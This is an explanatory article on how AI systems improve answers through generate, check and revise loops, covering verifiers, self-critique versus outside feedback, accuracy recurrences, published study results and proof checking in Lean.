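# Generate, Check and Revise: How AI Systems Improve Answers Through Repeated Verification

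## The parts of a generate, check and revise loop

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. In its simplest use, its first output is the answer. Many AI systems now treat that output as a draft. They check it, send the result back to the model and ask for a better version, repeating until a draft passes or the budget runs out. Researchers call this iterative refinement, self-repair or self-correction, depending on the field. Here, a *loop* is any system that generates a candidate answer, then repeatedly checks and revises it. A *round* is one pass through checking and revising.

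A loop improves the answer without changing the model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), calls this "inference refinement" and distinguishes it from training, which changes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers can later train a model on records of its loops, but a loop can run without that training.

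### Five parts and a notation

The *generator* writes a candidate answer. The *verifier*, which may be a test suite, a laboratory measurement, a person or another model, judges it. The verifier's report is the *feedback message*, which may be only the word "wrong" or may include details such as a line number and the value a program should have returned. The *reviser* uses the message to write the next draft, and is usually the generator with a different prompt. The *stopping rule* ends the process when a draft meets the acceptance rule, the condition for counting as finished, or when the process reaches a cap on rounds or cost.

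Write x for the task, y₀ for the first draft and y₁, y₂, …, yₜ for its successors. In pseudocode:

```
y[0] = generate(x)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    f[t] = verify(x, y[t])
    if accept(f[t]) or budget_spent:
        return y[t]
    y[t+1] = revise(x, y[0], f[0], ..., y[t], f[t])
```

This is close to the notation in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), where the reviser receives every earlier draft and message. Other designs keep less, such as the program-repair loop tested in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), which gives the model only the problem, its latest attempt and the latest error.

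*Outside feedback* is information about a draft that the generator could not have produced by rereading it, such as a test result or a measurement. In *self-critique*, a model judges its own draft without any other information. People confuse the two partly because the pseudocode looks the same.

Suppose the task is a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the verifier is a set of three tests. The first draft, y₀, returns the middle element:

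```
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

In round one this passes on [1, 2, 3] and fails on [3, 1, 2]. The test runner reports that the function returned 1 where the test expected 2. That message goes back to the model with the code, and the model writes y₁, which sorts the list first. In round two the unsorted list passes, but [4, 1, 3, 2] fails: the function returned 3, and the test expected 2.5. Since 2.5 is not in the list at all, the message points rather directly at the missing step, which is to average the two middle values when the list has even length:

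```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

This draft, y₂, passes all three tests in round three, and the loop returns it. The function would still crash on an empty list. No test covers that case, so the loop cannot detect the bug, and "accepted" means only that the draft satisfied this verifier.

Arimbur ran seven models through this kind of loop, with at most four repairs per problem. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% of the problems at the first attempt, 86.8% after one repair and 93.8% after four. The first two repairs accounted for 76% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the model. The hardest errors to fix were like the ones in the median example, where the code runs but gives a wrong result. The models repaired about 45% of these,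 compared with about 77% of errors from undefined names.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A loop makes sense only if the system can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. A hard sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for a missing digit in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The difference is even clearer in factorisation. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 by hand may mean trying every prime from 2 up to 83, the twenty-third, but checking 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. Whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

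For AI systems, the corresponding quantity is the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much better a system is at judging answers than at producing them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap in a way researchers can measure. The model generates n answers to each problem and a verifier selects one. The gap is the share of problems on which the selected answer is right, minus the share the model gets right with a single answer. A model that is right 60% of the time with a single answer, and 72% of the time when it chooses among eight of its own answers, has a gap of 12 points.

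The definition is broad enough to allow any selection rule, including choosing the answer that came up most often, and the paper uses this rule to demonstrate a gap. A positive gap therefore does not show that the model can tell whether a single draft is right, which is what the verifier in a loop must do.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort such gaps between checking and generating into three kinds. Computational gaps occur in problems like sudoku. Aesthetic gaps resemble a reader's ability to recognise great prose without being able to write it. Factual gaps separate recognising a fact from recalling it. The researchers studied factual gaps under controlled conditions by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to confirm a fact before it could produce the fact unprompted. In a theoretical result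 consistent with this, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model whose own probabilities serve as the scoring rule can become an accurate verifier while its chance of generating a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that began near zero can stay near zero.

A language model is not necessarily a good checker. A ten-line program that checks a sudoku applies the rules and cannot miss a repeated digit. A language model that reads the same grid produces text about whether it is correct, and that text can be wrong even when the rules are simple. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports gaps that are sometimes negative, meaning that the model's own judgement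 made the results worse. With one checking method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the relative gap was 7.46% for a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters, minus 6.09% for the 14-billion version and 4.61% for the 72-billion one. Model size does not explain that pattern. A different method gave the 14-billion model a small positive gap, so the gap depends on the checking method as well as the model.

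### Repeated sampling, the rival use of the budget

Every round of the loop takes computing time. A simpler way to use that time is *repeated sampling*, which means asking the same question many times independently and choosing one of the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Repeated sampling involves no revision, but it does need a way to find the right sample. For code, the tests provide one. Where no test exists, the usual choice is the most common answer, a procedure known as self-consistency.

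Comparing a revised answer with a first answer proves little, because three rounds of critique and rewriting take seven calls to the model, and seven independent attempts would probably have helped too. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared methods using equal numbers of tokens (the word fragments that models write), including those used for critiques. It tested small models, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on two mathematics benchmarks. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling with a vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. At 7 billion parameters on the harder benchmark, Self-Refine scored 66.7%, while voting scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens.

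To test judging separately, Mirzaei drew eight answers per question and chose among them in two ways, by asking the model to pick the best and by counting votes. On the harder benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model's picks were right 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, too close to tell apart. The disadvantage of letting the model pick shrank with model size, but these results don't show what happens in much larger models. The rewriting methods showed no such recovery within the range tested.

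All of those methods relied on self-critique. With outside feedback, revising and starting afresh are more evenly matched. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDABeaver*, gave seven models 213 broken programs for graphics processors and five calls per program. The models used the calls either for successive repairs, with test results after each, or for fresh attempts from the same starting point. Four models did better with repairs, by as much as 9.9 percentage points. Two did better with fresh attempts, and one showed no real difference. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had found similarly mixed results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that it was hard to predict when repair would do better. Arimbur argues that repair becomes more useful as models become more capable. That doesn't fit easily with CUDABeaver, where the strongest model, GPT-5.4, also had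 the largest loss from repairs, scoring 5.6 points lower than with fresh attempts.

A system can also divide its budget between revising a draft and starting again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five successive self-revisions and found no further benefit after the first. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), the system revises until the draft reaches a *fixed point*, an answer that another round leaves unchanged, then uses the remaining budget for a new independent attempt.

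### Where the loop came from

The loop's oldest ancestor is generate-and-test. Early AI researchers regarded it as close to a definition of problem solving, since they took a problem to consist of a test for solutions and a way to produce candidates. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes Heuristic DENDRAL, a Stanford program that looked for the structure that best explained an organic molecule's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Its generator came from an algorithm by Joshua Lederberg that could list every possible non-cyclical structure for a given composition without repeating any. The program used chemical knowledge to limit the search.

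In plain generate-and-test, a rejected candidate contributes nothing to the next one. Counterexample-guided synthesis, which lecture slides from the University of Washington trace to a 2006 conference paper, uses each failure to guide the next candidate. As *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) explains, a programmer writes code with holes in it and states what the finished code must do. A solver fills the holes so that the code works on one random input. A validator then searches for an input on which the code fails, and if it finds one, the solver must fill the holes so that the code works on that input too. For example, suppose the code is y = x × ??, where ?? is the hole, and y must equal x + x. If the random input is 0, any constant works, and the solver might propose 5. The validator returns x = 1, for which the code gives 5 instead of 2. The solver then proposes 2, which works for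 every input. For a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the same procedure found more than 1,024 constants after only 600 candidates.

The solver cannot propose code that fails on any earlier counterexample, but a language model may ignore the message, or fix one fault and bring back another. Li and colleagues found that the most common way for two of their models to get stuck was to resubmit an earlier attempt word for word.

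Self-Refine applied a very simple version of the loop to language models. One model wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it without additional training, using three prompts that each contained a few worked examples. The examples showed it how to name the faulty phrase and propose a concrete change. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the model suggested the formula n(n+1)/2 and used it in the next draft. The process ran for at most four rounds.

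Over seven tasks and three OpenAI models, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same model's one-step answer. Gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for dialogue responses, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 in mathematics. The models had trouble detecting their own mathematical errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and gains rose above five points once an outside source could flag the wrong answers. The largest improvements came on tasks scored by preference, often with GPT-4 standing in for human judges, though its choices matched theirs only roughly.

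Madaan and colleagues tested their method, Self-Refine, against sampling, and people preferred the refined output to all four of ChatGPT's separate attempts. Mirzaei's contrary result concerns mathematics, where Self-Refine had hardly helped, so the two findings are compatible. When Madaan's team reviewed failed cases, they traced only 6% to errors in applying good feedback. In the rest, the feedback had put the error in the wrong place or recommended the wrong fix.

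### Present uses

Coding agents are the most familiar example of this loop. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent responding to a bug report. It writes a patch, runs the project's tests, reads the error traces and revises the patch. They also find related methods in robotics, scientific discovery, clinical decision-making and education.

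*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to engineering design. Four language models turned written descriptions of systems, such as a blood glucose meter with a battery alarm, into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering models. An industrial checker listed the errors in each draft, and the loop repeated until there were none. The checker accepted 51.16% of the 604 first drafts, and all of them after repair. The checker tests only whether engineering software can use the SysMLv2 model, so a model of the wrong device could pass.

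Other loops refine candidate solutions to the abstract puzzles of the ARC Prize, a contest in machine reasoning. Proof-writing systems in research mathematics draft an argument, submit it to a grader or a proof checker, and revise the step that fails.

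## What happens when a model revises without outside feedback

LaVoie and colleagues' engineering loop stopped when an industrial checker found no more errors. Without such a checker, the model that wrote the draft must also judge it, a setting researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Each revision may fix a wrong answer, but it also risks replacing a right one.

Two rates describe the effect of one round of revision: the *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers it makes right, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses these terms, and other papers measure the same quantities under other names.

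### From two rates to a limit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use the two rates to predict accuracy after any number of rounds. They write CL for the chance that the model keeps a right answer, which is one minus the harm rate, and CS for the chance that it fixes a wrong one, which is the recovery rate. An answer that is right after round t was either right before and survived, or wrong before and got fixed. So the accuracy after round t is

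```
Acc[t] = CL × Acc[t-1] + CS × (1 - Acc[t-1])
       = a × Acc[t-1] + CS,      where a = CL - CS
```

At one particular accuracy, gains and losses cancel and a round changes nothing overall. Call it Upp. Putting Upp on both sides gives Upp = a × Upp + CS, and therefore

```
Upp = CS / (1 - CL + CS)
```

Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first equation leaves Acc[t] - Upp = a × (Acc[t-1] - Upp). Each round multiplies the distance from Upp by a, so after t rounds

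```
Acc[t] = Upp - a^t × (Upp - Acc[0])
```

A model is normally more likely to end up right if it starts from a right answer than from a wrong one. In that case a is between 0 and 1, so the distance between accuracy and Upp shrinks every round, and accuracy approaches Upp whatever its starting value.

If a model keeps 95% of its right answers (CL = 0.95) and fixes 20% of its wrong ones (CS = 0.20) in each round, then a is 0.75 and accuracy approaches a limit of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. When 60% of the first answers are right, 57% of all answers stay right and another 8% get fixed, so accuracy rises to 65% after one round and about 75% after five. When 90% of the first answers are right, 85.5% stay right and only 2% get fixed, so accuracy falls to 87.5% after one round and about 82% after five. CL and CS are the same in both cases, but accuracy falls in the second because the model starts with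 more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

Yang and colleagues call Upp an upper bound, but that is true only when the model's initial accuracy is below it. When they set the initial accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, accuracy converged on the same figure every time, so a model that started with all its answers right lost some of them.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) shows that a round of revision helps only if the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by Acc[0] / (1 - Acc[0]), where Acc[0] is the share of first answers that are right. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. A model that spoils 5% of its right answers must therefore fix more than 15% of its wrong ones in the first case and more than 95% in the second.

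A perfect verifier changes the arithmetic completely. It stops the loop as soon as an answer is right, so no right answer is ever lost and CL = 1. The limit becomes CS / CS, or 100%, and the formula reduces to

```
Acc[t] = 1 - (1 - CS)^t × (1 - Acc[0])
```

With CS still at 0.20, an accuracy that starts at 60% now reaches 68% after one round and 87% after five, and one that starts at 90% rises to 92% instead of falling. The same formula also covers repeated sampling with a perfect method for picking the right sample.

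### How far the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that each revision depends only on the latest answer. Yang and colleagues met this condition by showing the model only that answer, whereas Self-Refine and many other loops keep the whole history in the prompt. The derivation also assumes that the rates stay the same from round to round, and they report nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B. Across eight models and eight datasets, they measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy in the next several. The predictions followed the measured accuracy closely over five rounds. The revision prompt in these tests only asked the question again, so the close fit is weak evidence about loops with an elaborate critique step.

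A harder problem is that some questions are easier to fix than others. Suppose all the first answers are wrong. The model has a 50% chance per round of fixing each answer in one half of the set, but it can never fix the other half. A perfect verifier protects any answer that becomes right. The first round fixes 25% of the answers. If that recovery rate stayed constant, accuracy would reach 76% after five rounds and eventually approach 100%. It actually reaches 48% after five rounds and never passes 50%, since it can approach 100% only if every question is fixable. The recovery rate falls, even though the model hasn't changed, because the fixable questions leave the pool of wrong answers and the impossible ones stay.

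Yang and colleagues give each question its own rates and limit in the first version of their theory. The problem arises when they average over a dataset and treat the averages as constants. Reitich tested a related weakness with arithmetic problems of five depths. Rates pooled over all depths could mispredict accuracy when the mix of problems changed, and using separate rates for each depth reduced the average error. A harm rate measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to another.

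### The negative results of 2023 and 2024

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the doubts about self-critique widely known. Earlier papers had reported large gains, but their loops used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with the key and then without it. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for at most two rounds.

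On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when revision used the answer key, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it. GPT-4 lost less on GSM8K, the school word problems, falling from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same problems. GPT-4-Turbo did not improve on either test with any of three wordings of the review prompt.

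The GPT-4 result illustrates the two rates. On 200 questions, GPT-4 got 191 right at first and 183 after revising. Reitich points out that these totals don't show how many answers it fixed or spoiled. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 may have fixed none and spoiled eight, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. With the answer key, the score rose to 195. That loop never changes a right answer, so GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four. At this starting accuracy, a model that spoiled nine of its 191 right answers would have to fix every wrong one to break even.

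Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, the model had to write text that included a given set of concepts. In the published results, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first instruction, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

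The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned such objections into rules for a fair test. The first answer must be the best the system can produce with the information available to it. A method that searches the web only while revising fails this condition, since it could have searched before answering. A method that consults the answer key cannot be used in practice. In studies up to May 2024, the survey found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks. It did find that correction worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for correction.

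Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks that suit self-critique unusually well, such as those whose answers break into parts the model can check separately. A list of names, for example, is easier to check one name at a time than as a whole. They identified the feedback as the main weakness, as Madaan's team had when examining Self-Refine's failures.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured that weakness directly. It tested GPT-4 on problems whose answers a short program can check. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle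 with the names disguised. The test used 100 problems of each kind and allowed up to 15 rounds.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports only "wrong" | 15 fresh attempts, program picks | Right answers that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 15.5% |
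| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 97.1% |

The false rejection rates in the last column explain most of the results in the second. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer, usually citing links that the network did not contain. The loop then continued until it ran out of rounds and ended with worse answers than it started with. Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where false rejections were least common. People often cite the paper as though GPT-4 had failed on all four tasks.

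When the program marked an answer wrong without giving further detail, GPT-4 did about as well by starting over as by revising. On these tasks, the program's verdict therefore contributed far more than revision did. More detailed feedback made little difference except in Blocksworld, where identifying the first error raised the score to 87%.

In the table, GPT-4 solved 68% of Blocksworld problems within 15 attempts and 72% within 25, still well short of the 100% limit. If every problem had a 40% chance of success on each attempt, 15 attempts would solve 99.95% of them. Some problems were evidently far harder for GPT-4 than others, and a perfect verifier cannot help with a problem that the model almost never solves.

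### Helpful and harmful flips since then

Newer studies usually report the flips in each direction, which makes results much easier to compare. Zhang's study covers 29 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on three tests: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K, and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The results were by far the worst on BoolQ, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models.

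Two models in Zhang's tests had nearly identical recovery rates. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones (19.1%). Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It fell because it started at 89.3%, above the 86.5% limit that the recurrence gives for its two rates. The 8B model started at 17.4%, well below its limit of about 65%.

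That 17.4% is suspect, though, because Llama 2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K in tests by Huang and colleagues three years earlier. The 8B model's first attempt was probably far from its best. If so, some of the gain came from a second chance to answer properly, the flaw that Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

The wording of the instruction to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ answers to reconsider under five instructions, and average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least under a neutral instruction. When instructions more strongly encouraged a change, models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of correct answers they changed to wrong ones rose even more.

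Because revision can help on some questions and hurt on others, Zhang also tried a small classifier that decides from the first answer alone whether to revise. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything, and 86.0% with the classifier. On Corr2Cause, the classifier for another model blocked every useful revision, leaving accuracy at 56.1%, compared with 83.7% if the model had revised everything. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show for every model that the classifier was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

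### Drift in free text, inertia in multiple choice

The form of the answer may affect how readily a model changes it. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked six models the same questions both as multiple choice and with free written answers. One set of questions was about what ambiguous pronouns referred to, and the other was about common misconceptions. The models revised for five rounds and could see their earlier answers.

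When models answered in their own words, the first one or two rounds of revision fixed many errors. After that, accuracy levelled off or dropped as the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones or wandered from the question, a pattern the paper calls semantic drift. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually kept their first choice, whether it was right or wrong. The paper calls this logit inertia, after the scores (logits) by which a model ranks the options.

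With constant rates, the recurrence moves accuracy towards its limit from one side only, so it cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. Either the rates changed between rounds or the growing history affected the answers, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Some flips may also not have been real, because other language models graded the free-form answers, and an inconsistent grader can mark the same answer right in one round and wrong in the next.

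Models don't always stick to their first answers on multiple-choice questions, either. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA in a single round of revision, so it must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Their prompt asked the model to look for problems in its answer, whereas Rahmani and colleagues asked it only to review its previous responses. Given Zhang's findings about wording, that difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

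### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

More accurate models may be worse at fixing their own mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked models to check their work on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and fixed 5 of them (16.7%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (26.8%) and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29.1%). Li's explanation is that strong models make few arithmetic mistakes, so their remaining errors come from misreading the problem or reasoning about it wrongly, which rereading does not expose. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

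The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and Li's results give little reason to trust them to do that accurately. A simpler explanation for the finding is that the questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be harder. The same selection effect made the recovery rate fall between rounds in the example above.

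*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how often five models' answers flipped between right and wrong on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On the questions without answer options, the counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by far the strongest of the five, fixed about 9% of its errors, the lowest rate in the group, while DeepSeek V3.1 fixed about 22%. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini fixed about 25%, and only one other model did better. So the pattern Li describes occurs in a recent model, but it depends on the task.

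Li's study also measures noticing an error separately from fixing it, and finds the two only loosely connected. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% but fixed slightly more. A model can happen to reach the right answer by solving the problem again, even if it didn't notice the error. The recognition rates cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. They don't measure how often a model rejects correct solutions, which was the error that made results worse in Stechly's experiments.

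*Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested five models on four-option questions, telling them only when an answer was wrong. All five were more accurate than with unaided reflection, by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The models may have contributed little to these gains, because a random guess among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time.

A model can also try to find where it went wrong. In Li's experiment, asking models to name the faulty step and then correct it cut GPT-3.5's recovery rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek fixed 8 errors instead of 5, although Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models.

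Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, got better results by having the model write its reasoning one self-contained step at a time. After a wrong answer, the model picks out the first step it cannot justify. The harness deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When they used the answer key to identify wrong answers, the method corrected 34% more of them than the same procedure applied to ordinary reasoning text. When the models judged their own answers, the method matched or beat methods that rewrite the whole answer.

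### Where self-critique helps

The clearest gains come from problems whose answers the model can check by following explicit steps. Stav and colleagues used Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but anyone can check one by going through the clauses in order. One round of self-critique improved all five models:

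| Model | First answer | After self-critique | Right answers lost, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 0% |

A graph colouring is as easy to check as a SAT solution, yet GPT-4 had rejected almost every correct colouring. The newer models apparently check more reliably, at least for formulas like these. But self-critique works best on a task where nobody needs to rely on it, because a few lines of code can check a SAT solution without error.

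Elsewhere in the study, the gains were smaller and the losses larger. On the multiple-choice BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell by half a percentage point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it initially got 11.0% right. After revision, it got about three quarters of those questions wrong but answered a slightly larger number of others correctly, ending at 13.5%. That difference is too small to be statistically significant, and the model seems to have been guessing again much more than correcting its mistakes.

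Within BBEH, models improved more on tasks that two language-model judges had rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. On tasks that the judges rated as hard to verify and requiring little reasoning, such as recommending a film, models tended to barely improve or get worse.

Self-critique sometimes helped in word games, where a move can be better or worse without being exactly right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word at once. But in Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns, whatever the clue's quality, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

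Revision may also polish writing without making it more correct. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a study of literary translation by nine models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the source text improved less, and less consistently. This fits the original Self-Refine results, where dialogue improved a great deal and mathematics almost not at all.

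None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Stav and colleagues came closest, but they used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 for Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman. Zhang's set includes some models that reason at length before answering, but for one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about half of the first attempts on GSM8K. Such models may already check their work before giving a first answer, which would leave fewer errors to catch in a separate round. Developers can also train models to correct themselves. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, not with independent attempts using the same number of calls. Independent attempts did better for Mirzaei's small models, but this comparison remains untested for the newer ones.

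Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that work on self-correction without outside feedback had become rare. Almost every new system in their collection bases its critique on something outside the model, such as the result of running the code, a retrieved document or a solver's output.

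## Feedback from tests, proof checkers and experiments

Outside feedback ranges from a proof checker's verdict to the yield of a chemical reaction. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from most to least decisive. The times are typical, and a large job of any kind can take much longer.

| Source | What goes in | What comes back | Time per check | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
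| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Acceptance, or the step that fails | Seconds to minutes | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Compiler and tests | A program | Error messages, expected and actual results | Seconds to minutes | Inputs that no test covers |
| Scoring program or simulator | A program or design | One or more numbers | Seconds to hours | Whatever the score omits or approximates |
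| Retrieved documents | A search query | Passages of text | Seconds | Whether a passage is true and applies to the case |
| Physical experiment | A recipe or design | Noisy measurements | Hours to weeks | Conditions that nobody tried |

Experiments come last even though they are the only check on the real object, because a single measurement settles so little.

### Proof checkers and the statements they check

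Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Suppose a model has to prove that any whole number added to itself gives an even number, and first writes this:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line is the statement: for every n there is some k with n + n = 2k. The second line offers n itself as k, and `rfl` is a request to confirm that the two sides are equal just by unfolding definitions. That doesn't work when n is unknown, so Lean rejects the proof and reports that n + n and 2 * n do not match. The choice of k was right, and only its justification failed. The model can therefore keep the first half and replace the second with a procedure for simple arithmetic:

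```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

Lean accepts this version. Research proofs go through the same cycle of attempt, error message and repair, but with hundreds of steps. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one kind of agent translates the theorem into Lean and another writes the proof. When a goal is too hard to prove directly, the proof agent splits it into smaller claims, but it must first prove in Lean that these claims together imply the goal. Several agents can then work on separate claims at the same time, and their finished proofs are certain to combine into a proof of the goal.

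On 248 theorems whose statements were already in Lean, Turing Agent proved about 83% with either of two models. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did slightly worse with one model and slightly better with the other, so Turing Agent's specialized design made little difference to proving these theorems. The design mattered much more for translating statements into Lean, where Lean's checks are least informative.

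Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. One theorem that Turing Agent verified concerns random 3-SAT, in which random clauses join a logical formula until no setting of its n variables satisfies it. The number of clauses this takes is H(n), and the theorem limits how much that number varies. Compare these two versions, in simplified notation:

```
∃ C, ∀ n ≥ 3, Var(H n) ≤ C * n
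∀ n ≥ 3, ∃ C, Var(H n) ≤ C * n
```

The first line states the real theorem, that one constant C works for every n. The second allows a different C for each n, so any finite variance satisfies it and the claim is trivial. The two lines contain the same symbols in a different order, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either.

Lean often accepts translations that don't preserve a theorem's original meaning. Turing Agent translated 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. When it used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Lean accepted 142 of the translations, but only 88 of those preserved the original meaning. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 139 and 82. With both models, more than a third of the accepted translations had the wrong meaning, even though Turing Agent had reviewed their meaning before submitting them. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made the final judgement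 about meaning, so any mistakes it made affect these counts.

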